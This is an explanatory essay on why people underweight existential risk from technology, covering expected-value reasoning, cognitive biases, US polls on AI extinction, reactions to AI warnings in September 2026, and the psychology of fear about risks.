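# Why people underweight existential risk from technology, and how they react to alarming AI headlines

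## What it means to underweight an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the technological sources that researchers discuss most. Many people who hear a warning about such a risk find it interesting, agree that it might come true, and carry on as before. The explanations that psychologists, economists and philosophers have proposed include errors in judging rare events and very large numbers, distrust, more pressing worries, and the possibility that the doubters have good reasons. Choosing among these explanations requires some idea of what a proportionate response would be, and people disagree about that too.

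The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) applies it to four kinds of outcome: extinction; permanent stagnation, where humanity survives but never comes near the technology it could have had; futures where humanity gets that technology but ends up in a dismal state beyond repair; and futures that begin well and then go permanently wrong. Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction is catastrophic when it comes early, since the universe will eventually become unable to support life and humanity will die out in every scenario.

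A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment, like the error of a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning. Random variation in the readings would make the scale unreliable but not biased. Two people can also reason carefully from the same evidence about AI and arrive at different probabilities without either being biased.

Underweighting a risk means giving it less belief, feeling or priority than some standard calls for, so anyone who says people underweight a risk has to name the standard. Bostrom similarly says how to value a loss before he measures a risk's seriousness by how many people it affects, how badly, and how probable it is. A person who gives extinction about the right weight by a standard that counts only the living can still underweight it by one that counts future generations.

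### Where the weight can go missing

Suppose there is a 1% chance that some technology kills all eight billion people alive. The *expected* number of deaths is then 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000. This is the average of the two possible death tolls, zero and eight billion, weighted by how likely each one is.

Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand, when the evidence supports one in a hundred, arrives at an expected toll of 800,000 deaths. A second person accepts the 1% but reacts to eight billion deaths roughly as they would to eighty million, which psychologists call scope neglect, and arrives at the same toll. A third gets both the probability and the size of the harm right but still never votes, donates or complains about the risk. These three people behave alike, but different things would change their minds. Better evidence about the probability, for example, wouldn't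 sway anyone who already accepts the 1%.

The step from belief to priority is the hardest to assess, because a sensible priority depends on whether anyone can do anything about the risk. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, worked out a standard for this step that counts only people now alive. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's average annual output per person of about $85,000. The sum buys protection for the whole of a person's remaining life, so Jones spreads it over a decade or two and then adjusts for how well the spending works. In his model the best share of national income to spend, *s*, satisfies

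*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones cautiously guesses that it is 0.01, and he takes the risk to be 1% and the value of a person's remaining life to be 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, which makes *s* a little under 2% of national income. Most of the scenarios he ran justify spending at least 1% a year, but the best amount can be zero where the risk is low and spending barely reduces it. By Jones's standard, then, a person who believes in the danger and does nothing is not underweighting it if they are right that nothing would help.

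Governments have spent far less than this standard recommends on at least one extinction risk. In *Existential AI risk*, a commentary on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) roughly estimates that US asteroid defense cost about $3 billion and lowered the chance of a strike wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. Across 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected lives saved at around $750,000 each, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones. Public opposition does not explain the low spending, since only 9% of adults in a 2023 Pew survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense.

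Chevalier offers several explanations for the low spending. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, which is a value judgment. Each country also has a strategic reason to let others pay, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. People may also have trouble understanding low probabilities, the only one of these explanations that would be a cognitive bias.

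### The trouble with expected value

Eighty million expected deaths is a good guide to action only if people ought to choose by expected value, and philosophers dispute that. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay, begins with an easy choice between a charity that saves one life for certain and another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so anyone choosing by expected value would pick it. But they would also have to pick a charity with a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives, because that also saves ten in expectation. They would then be letting a person die for a chance that will almost certainly come to nothing. Decision theorists use the term fanaticism for the view that a tiny enough probability of a great enough good can always beat a sure thing.

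This problem arises quickly with existential risk because the stakes can be so large. Bostrom's most conservative estimate of the number of people who could still live on Earth is 10¹⁶. By that estimate, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation.

Giving up the rule also creates problems. In another of the essay's examples, a devil visits a person with one year to live and offers ten happy years instead, at a 0.1% risk of immediate death. He then offers a hundred years for about another 0.1%, and so on. Each trade seems worth taking, but after some 50,000 of them the chance of surviving is below one in 10²¹. To avoid this, the person must at some point refuse a tenfold longer life because of a tiny extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities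 and Enormous Values* (2021) that every theory of uncertain prospects is reckless about tiny chances, timid about tiny risks, or inconsistent in how it ranks options.

A 1% risk is far above the probabilities in these cases. A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, gives the example of airline pilots, who train for engine failures that happen about once in 400,000 flight hours, and nobody thinks they have been tricked into doing so. The post suggests one in a million as a cautious limit above which the worry about tiny probabilities does not apply. Petra Kosonen argues that even people who ignore small probabilities need not ignore extinction. According to a summary of her *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly cut the risk by at least one in 100,000. That figure is for a collective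 effort, and a single donor or voter makes a far smaller difference. The worry applies more strongly to them, although it also applies to voting in a national election.

A more serious difficulty is that the 1% has no data behind it comparable to the millions of flights that support the engine-failure rate. Bostrom concedes that estimates of total existential risk "rely heavily on subjective judgment." Several commenters on the forum post thought this was the real problem, because an invented number can be wrong by many orders of magnitude, while a small number backed by good statistics need not trouble anyone. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* contains a related argument that evidence is often too coarse to determine the probability of a very unlikely outcome, which sometimes justifies treating that probability as zero.

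Bostrom instead treats the same uncertainty as a reason for caution, since a cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a lion lives in it. When an analysis puts the probability of a disaster at almost nothing, the chance that the analysis contains a mistake may be much larger than that probability. Expected value therefore seems a fair standard for judging someone who already accepts a risk of 1%, but it has much less force against someone who thinks nobody can put a number on the risk.

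### Two catalogues of biases

Two works list biases that might distort judgments of existential risk. The earlier is *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a 2008 book chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI. It covers ten topics, including the availability heuristic (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind), hindsight bias, overconfidence, and the habit of looking only for evidence that confirms what one already thinks. Nine come from the experimental study of judgment. The tenth is the bystander effect from social psychology, in which people respond more slowly to an emergency when others are present. Yudkowsky does not say how he chose the ten, and he warns that they are a small part of the field.

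The cognitive scientists Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) compiled the biases in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* from existing lists, including reviews of biases in project management and organizational change, a general online list, and Yudkowsky's chapter. They picked out the biases that seemed relevant to AI, searched the literature on them and their remedies, and dropped any with weak evidence or no convincing example, which left twenty headings. New entries include normalcy bias, the expectation that things will go on as usual despite signs of danger, and the ostrich effect, the avoidance of bad news.

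The number twenty deserves limited weight because, as Roy-Stang and Davies point out, researchers have named more than 200 biases, some are duplicates under different names, and nobody has a good account of how they relate. The overlap between the two catalogues is also weak confirmation, since one drew on the other.

Both works use experiments about dice, causes of death or a fictional bank teller to infer how people might think about extinction. Neither tests how the biases it describes affect reactions to AI warnings. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk existed yet. Roy-Stang and Davies propose studies that would help to fill the gap, including a survey on whether people who see a high risk of catastrophe are less likely to act if they think others are doing nothing. They also predict errors in both directions, since repeated headlines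 about doom could make people overestimate the danger of AI, while repeated advertisements about safe products could make them underestimate it.

### Three ways to show a bias

Researchers can show a bias by comparing people's answers with an outside estimate. Yudkowsky describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues of how people judge the frequency of different causes of death. People thought that accidents kill about as many as disease does, when disease kills about 16 times as many. Researchers can measure the size and direction of an error like this when they have good records, but there are none for human extinction. They usually rely instead on estimates from experts or forecasters, which are also judgments. If experts and the public give different estimates, researchers need further evidence to find out who is mistaken.

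We can check whether a person's judgments are consistent with each other without knowing the truth. In the best-known example, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and asked 88 undergraduates to rank statements about her by probability. About 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller." The first can't be more probable than the second, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that a person could make the same error about AI by thinking a particular company is more likely to build human-level AI than anyone is.

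When a person's answers are inconsistent in this way, at least one must be wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show whether the person takes the risk too lightly or too seriously. People whose answers are consistent can also be badly wrong. The size of the effect also depends on conditions. In a replication that Roy-Stang and Davies cite, 58% of participants made the error about Linda, and a small incentive for the right answer reduced this to 33%.

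Another approach is to change something that shouldn't affect people's answers and see whether it does. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at either 15 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 among those who saw 15 and 45 among those who saw 65. Wording can have a similar effect. In an experiment about a disease threatening 600 people, 72% chose a treatment that would save 200 of them, but only 22% chose the same treatment when the description said that 400 would die.

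Experiments like these give good evidence of cause because the researcher changes only one thing, but they don't show what the correct estimate is. If two wordings of an AI warning led people to estimate the risk at 2% and 6%, the wording would clearly matter, but the true figure could still be 0.1% or 30%. The effect also shows an error only if a careful person would ignore what the researcher changed, such as the number on a wheel. A careful person might consider who gave a warning, since some sources know more than others.

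### Bias as an accusation

Yudkowsky warned that knowing about biases is dangerous to people who look for them only in their opponents. He cites experiments in which Taber and Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The politically knowledgeable students were more prone to biased reasoning because they had more material for attacking arguments they disliked. Learning about a new bias can do the same harm. Someone alarmed about AI can accuse the unconcerned of being unable to imagine what they have never seen, and a skeptic can reply that the alarmed have watched too many films about killer robots. Both could be right about each other without having learned anything about AI.

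Explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. Philosophers call the assumption that it does the genetic fallacy. Yudkowsky advises looking for an opponent's factual errors first and, if there are none, asking why the psychology matters. He imagines a novel in which an asteroid destroys civilization. A critic might call the book apocalyptic and its author naive about technology, and this could be good criticism of the novel, but estimating how often asteroids strike requires studying astronomy and the historical record.

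## What people say about AI and extinction, and how high they rank it

Many Americans tell pollsters that AI might wipe out humanity, so disbelief alone can't explain why people hear the warnings and carry on. Polls since 2023 have put the share at anywhere from 9% to 73%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions asked.

The research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) got the lowest figure by asking about extinction within ten years. The highest, from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), measures concern about threats to human survival. YouGov (2023) asked more than 20,000 people a similar question. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a later YouGov poll for Yahoo News. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the results of a poll of registered voters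 by the magazine The Argument. The figures from the firm Public First's poll for POLITICO come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

| Poll | US sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | How likely AI is to cause human extinction within 10 years, and within 50 | At least moderately likely: 9% and 22% |
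| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Likely: 27% |
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | How concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | Very or somewhat concerned: 46% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | Very or somewhat likely: 53% |
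| POLITICO/Public First, 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | At least a moderate risk: 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | How concerned people are that future AI could threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned: 73% |

One person could seem worried in one of these polls and unworried in another without changing their mind. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% might tell The Argument that it isn't likely, Public First that the risk is moderate, and Quinnipiac that they are very concerned.

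"Concerned" is the most ambiguous of these words. Rethink Priorities points out that people may take it to mean how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible could still call it very concerning because it would be terrible.

In POLITICO's poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity by AI almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The share who take the danger seriously could therefore be 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on which answers are counted. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the widest total. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, went further, although people can rate a risk as moderate without being terrified. Landymore also reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

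Whether a poll asks about concern or likelihood doesn't explain all the variation in results. When YouGov asked about both in 2023, the totals were 46% for concern and 44% for likelihood. The Yahoo and Argument polls both asked about likelihood, yet their results are 26 points apart. One sampled all adults and the other registered voters, one asked about humanity's destruction and the other about its extinction, and they were conducted seven months apart. The polls don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

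YouGov also checked whether its first poll had made people more alarmed. In that poll, it mentioned a proposed pause in AI research and fears of profound risks before asking about extinction. In a second poll, it left this out and let people answer that AI could not end humanity. Concern was almost unchanged, and 10% said it was impossible for AI to end humanity.

When Rethink Priorities asked people in a separate survey to estimate the chance of extinction from AI, 13% said exactly zero, but the median answer was 15%, far above the 1% risk in Jones's spending calculation. If these answers reflect real beliefs, most people who do nothing about AI have some reason other than thinking the probability is negligible. But Rethink Priorities warns that questions on a subject this unfamiliar can produce pseudo-opinions, answers that people make up on the spot.

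### The gap between belief and priority

The Argument's poll also asked voters for their top two issues. While 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, only 6% listed AI, and 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't list AI. That leaves 2% of voters who did both, or about 7% of those who expect extinction. Among voters who don't expect it, about 5% listed AI. Expecting extinction from AI seems to make voters hardly any more likely to rank it as a top issue.

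The 7% is imprecise because the figures behind it are rounded. The 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the overlap is between 1% and 3% of voters. That means between about 4% and 11% of people who expect extinction from AI rank it among their top two issues. Even at the top of that range, roughly nine in ten of them name two other issues ahead of it.

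In these figures, a voter who ranks AI third looks the same as one who never thinks about it, so it is too strong to say that people don't care. Some of those who did list AI may have been thinking of jobs, so the number who listed it because of extinction may be even smaller.

AI also ranks low on other measures of salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind and how high people rank it. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all in daily life about any negative effects of AI. When asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. Nuclear war still led in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where respondents could pick up to three likely causes and 55% included it.

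YouGov asked people in Britain what they think of first when AI comes up. 18% said the risk to humanity's survival, while 50% said effects on everyday life such as jobs (*Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*). YouGov published this in the week of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, when newspapers were printing many warnings about extinction.

More people worry about familiar harms. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation and 83% about its effects on privacy. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years.

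People support action on AI when pollsters ask about it directly. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Independent safety standards had 86% support, even if they slowed development. About eight in ten adults want the government to make human control of AI a priority, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), which summarizes a September poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. None of these questions required respondents to put AI ahead of other issues, as a ranking would.

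Rethink Priorities found that people who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely were also more supportive of pausing AI research. But worry in daily life was more closely correlated with expecting AI to do more harm than good overall than with expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that losing a job may be easier to imagine than extinction, even for people who believe in both.

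Jain similarly argues that the danger stays theoretical until voters see effects in their own lives. Voters in The Argument's poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common. Jain compares this to abortion in the United States, where polls showed that ending the constitutional right was unpopular but didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. If AI follows that pattern, its current low ranking is a poor guide to how voters would respond to a disaster.

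SmarterArticles notes that most people in the Yahoo poll thought AI likely to destroy humanity, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This is weak evidence that people are indifferent to the risk, because one person giving up a chatbot would barely reduce it.

### The reasons people give

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, which had been polling on AI that spring, ran a survey about the statement and found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. It then asked 1,101 new respondents to explain their answers in their own words, and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes. One explanation could count under several themes.

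Among those who disagreed, the most common objection was that other priorities mattered more (36%), followed by the views that AI would not cause extinction (23.4%) and that it was not a threat yet (21.6%). People often gave "other priorities" and "not yet" together. Smaller groups thought that humans would keep AI under control (8.8%), mentioned its benefits (8.8%), or said that it wasn't capable of causing such harm (5%). Only 2.9%, about ten people, dismissed the idea as science fiction.

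Fewer than a quarter of the people who rejected the statement said they did so because AI won't cause extinction. The wording may have encouraged them to talk about priorities instead, since it compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A person could reject that comparison and still want governments to do something about AI. Many of the people who gave "not yet" answers saw no reason to worry now because AI is currently harmless, but didn't say there would be time to act later.

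Among respondents younger than the median age, 43.3% mentioned other priorities, often climate change, compared with 27.8% of older respondents. The researchers had not planned this comparison and wanted a larger sample to confirm it.

Reasons like these may be rationalizations. Someone who dismisses AI risk because it sounds like a film plot might write that climate change is more urgent, which is a more respectable answer to give a researcher. So the low figure for science fiction doesn't show that the association has little influence. The study also covers only people who rejected the statement, so it provides no direct evidence of why The Argument's believers rank other issues higher, although "other priorities" is an obvious guess.

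### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and explained why in a post on X. He had worked there and at its rival OpenAI on pretraining, the stage when a model first learns from huge amounts of data. He accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives." The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

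Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed him, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Others had already made the same claim and given similar odds. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had given a chance of 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk had put it as high as 20%. AI researchers have an informal name, p(doom), for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Hubinger's warning reached an unusually large audience. SmarterArticles lists CBS, the BBC and the Guardian among the outlets that carried it.

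According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but to outsiders it sounded more like an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Many commentators treated Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's public share sale.

Within days, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the top US companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. Landymore reports that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it.

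Politicians disagree about the danger. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing, and wanted to "pump the brakes" until rules were in place, Common Dreams reported. President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings about extinction. He opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage, according to the Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

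### What moved, and what can't be traced to September

American opinion had soured on AI long before Coxon resigned. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

| Year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

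Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The figure has barely moved since then. Pew worded the question differently in 2021 (Pew Research Center 2026, questionnaire), but this can't explain a jump that came later. The question doesn't mention extinction. Pew ran its latest survey in June 2026, before the September warnings, so it can't show whether they had any effect.

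Concern about extinction in particular has fallen as well as risen. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race in April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, and YouGov (2023) found 43% that November. The share was down to 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and YouGov found 43% in June 2025. A rise after September 2026 could therefore look large or small depending on which earlier poll is used as the baseline.

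The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

Several polls followed the September warnings. In addition to the POLITICO and Quinnipiac results, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow development but not stop it. It is tempting to compare these polls with older ones, but the result depends on which pair one picks:

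- The Yahoo poll of October 2025 found 53% who thought AI likely to destroy humanity, and POLITICO's found 63% who saw at least a moderate risk. That looks like a rise of ten points.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, found 80% concerned about AI. In September 73% were concerned about human survival, which looks like a fall of seven points.
- In May 71% told YouGov and The Economist that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The AP-NORC poll in September found 64%, another apparent fall.

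Each of these differences combines any real change in opinion with the effect of a change in the question, the sample or the pollster's methods. For example, a real rise of five points would not show up if the later wording lowered the result by five points.

Quinnipiac repeated one question, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March, 55% of Americans thought it would, and in September 53% did. The March margin of error was 3.3 points, so this is no detectable change. This suggests that the warnings had not turned people against AI in general, but someone could become much more worried about extinction without changing their view of how AI affects their daily life.

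YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, is the closest match on extinction itself. The share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If the warnings caused the rise, they affected liberals but not conservatives, perhaps because Trump had dismissed them. But the comparison covers three years, so liberals may have become more worried well before September. British opinion also shifted, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed the same week's warnings.

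A better design is to ask the same people the same question twice. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports surveys from February and March and again from June and July, with 1,241 people taking part in both. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Most of the respondents were the same people, so a different mix of respondents can't account for the rise in opposition to data centers.

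Even a third round of that survey in late September could not have isolated the effect of Coxon's and Hubinger's posts. Amodei's essay came out the same week, and Quinnipiac introduced its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. So many people heard all of this at once that researchers had no obvious unexposed group for comparison. Quinnipiac's 73% shows that concern was widespread three weeks after the resignation, but pollsters would have to ask the same question again to find out whether it lasted.

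There is little visible protest. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a photograph of a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a city council hearing on AI safety in the autumn. The group is far smaller than the tens of millions of adults that POLITICO's 17% would represent, though one photograph can't show the size of a movement.

Voters alarmed about AI also had no obvious party to choose in November. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

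Opposition to data centers became a prominent issue in major races as the midterm elections approached, but it had more to do with local concerns than with extinction. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 72% of people who opposed an AI data center in their community chose electricity costs from a list of possible reasons, and 64% chose water use. The Annenberg surveys had already shown growing opposition by July, so September's warnings about extinction can't have started it.

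## Why a warning about AI can feel exciting instead of frightening

In his June 2016 TED talk, *Can We Build AI Without Losing Control Over It?*, the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris described how progress in AI could destroy humanity. He called the scenario both terrifying and likely, then predicted that most of his audience would find it "kind of cool." He thought people wouldn't react this way to a talk about a coming famine, because "death by science fiction" is fun in a way that famine isn't.

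Harris called this excitement "a failure to detect a certain kind of danger." He argued that people who had registered the danger would not be enjoying themselves, so their pleasure is a sign that they haven't. His complaint was more about feelings than beliefs. He thought people felt less alarm about AI than they would about a famine. He found it hard to see how AI would not destroy us, yet he admitted that he couldn't summon the right emotion either.

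But the famine and the AI scenario differ in several ways. Famines have happened many times, and most people have seen photographs of one. Harris put the audience's grandchildren in the famine but spoke only of "us" in the AI scenario. AI might help cure Alzheimer's, as he said, while a famine has no benefits. Machines that improve themselves also give people something new to think about. A listener could enjoy thinking about them and still dread the outcome, just as a virologist may find a lethal virus fascinating. Psychologists have studied several of these differences, though mostly with dangers other than AI.

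### Liking a technology makes it seem safer

People who like a technology tend to think it is both useful and safe, and people who dislike it tend to think it is neither. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by how much they like it. In reality, risks and benefits tend to go together, since societies rarely tolerate something dangerous that has little use. But people rate vaccines and antibiotics high in benefit and low in risk, and cigarettes the reverse. Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that such ratings followed how much people liked each activity overall.

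Careful reasoning could produce the same pattern if, for example, people subtract a thing's benefits from its risks before they answer. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) asked 54 Australian psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. To limit careful reasoning, they gave about half the students only 5.2 seconds per rating. The average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. A correlation of −1 would mean the two ratings always moved in opposite directions, and 0 that they were unrelated.

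In a second experiment, 213 students in Oregon read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student learned only about risks or only about benefits. After a text about the good safety record of nuclear power, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10. The benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention benefits. Texts about high benefits also lowered the perceived risk. But many individuals did not follow the pattern. When a text changed the judgment it addressed as intended, the other judgment moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

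The main result has held up well. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about high benefits lowered risk ratings by 0.62 points on a ten-point scale, and reading about high risks lowered benefit ratings by 1.01 points. Reading about low benefits did not raise risk ratings. The link between risk and benefit ratings was somewhat stronger among people in a pleasant mood, which may be relevant to an audience enjoying a talk.

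Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that feelings may not be the cause. People might simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good," and answer accordingly.

Someone who gets a lot of help from a chatbot might therefore judge AI to be safer than they would otherwise. But a shift of about half a point on a ten-point scale is too small to make a frightening technology seem harmless. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites surveys in which the public sees AI as both a risk and an opportunity.

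The affect heuristic predicts that people who like AI will think its risk is low, so it also doesn't explain why Harris felt no fear despite thinking the risk was high.

### Knowing about a danger without fearing it

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that judging a risk and fearing it are partly separate. People judge a risk mostly by how likely and how bad the outcome is, but their fear depends more on how vividly they can picture it, how soon it will come and what they have been through before. Many people are afraid of flying even though they know a crash is very unlikely, yet feel calm in a car, which is more dangerous. When judgment and fear conflict, fear often determines what people do.

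Damasio and his colleagues studied people who seemed to know about a danger without fearing it. Players in their experiment drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but had occasional losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose money overall. The other two paid $50 a card and were safer. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, understood the game and wanted to win, but they kept returning to the losing decks and often went bankrupt. Just before drawing from a risky deck, healthy players showed a change in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, that the patients did not show.

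This is the best evidence that a missing emotion can lead to bad choices, but the brain damage may have impaired more than fear. Loewenstein and colleagues also point out that the patients would have done better than healthy players if the risky decks had paid more on average. Lack of fear is a handicap only when the danger is worth avoiding, and people disagree about whether that is true of AI.

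In healthy people, worry and caution tend to go together. Loewenstein and his coauthors asked 115 students to imagine discovering that their taxi driver was drunk, when the only alternative was to walk five miles. On scales from 0 to 5, the students rated their own worry at 3.71 and the average student's at 3.16. They rated their own likelihood of getting out at 2.93 and the average student's at 2.39. Students who saw a bigger gap in worry also tended to see a bigger gap in the likelihood of getting out, with a correlation of 0.58. The ride was imaginary, though, and the correlation doesn't show that worry would have made anyone leave the taxi.

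Fear also seems to respond weakly to probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a brief, painful electric shock. People would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, but $7 and $10 to avoid the same chances of a shock. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people are frightened by their mental picture of the shock, which is the same whatever its probability. If so, raising an estimate of extinction risk from 1% to 10% would barely change how a reader feels, even though it would multiply the expected deaths by ten.

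A related experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee failed to replicate. They asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When the chance of getting either prize was 1%, 70% chose the kiss, compared with 35% when both were certain. This suggested that emotion counts for more when an outcome is unlikely. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the choice with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 47% choosing the kiss when it was unlikely and 51% when it was certain. The replication project didn't repeat the shock experiment, but that experiment's striking results still deserve some caution.

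Even if those numbers are right, they show people paying a lot to avoid a 1% chance of something unpleasant. People who vividly picture an AI catastrophe might then worry too much about a small risk. Under the theory, Harris's audience would be relaxed only if their picture of the catastrophe was faint or enjoyable. His talk gave them little to picture, since he compared humanity to ants on a building site but never described how a machine would kill anyone.

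Naming a specific cause of death can greatly change how people respond to a risk. In one study of airline travel insurance, people would pay more for cover against death from "terrorist acts" than from "all possible causes," which includes terrorism. A warning that AI could kill everyone is more like the second policy, because it doesn't specify how people would die.

### Distance in time

Fear usually grows as a danger gets closer, even when its probability and severity stay the same. In an experiment, Breznitz told people they would get a strong electric shock in 3, 6 or 12 minutes. The 12-minute group had a lower average heart rate than the others. Monat found a similar pattern in heart rate, skin conductance and how anxious people said they were.

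Welch offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 declined. When the time came, the task was the same but now imminent, and six of the nine backed out. None of the 49 changed their minds.

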